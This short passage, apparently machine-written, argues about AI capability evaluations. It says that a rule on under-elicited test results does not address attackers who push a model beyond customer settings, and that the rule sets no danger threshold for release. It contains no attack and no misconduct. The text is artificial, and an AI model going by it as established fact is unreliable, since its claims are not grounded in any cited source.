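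That rule would cover results from an outdated checkpoint or a test without the usual tools. It wouldn't be enough for a model that someone might misuse, because attackers don't limit themselves to what ordinary customers get. It also wouldn't set the score at which a model is too dangerous to release. Nobody knows in advance what score a new model should get, whereas a proficiency sample comes with an expected value.
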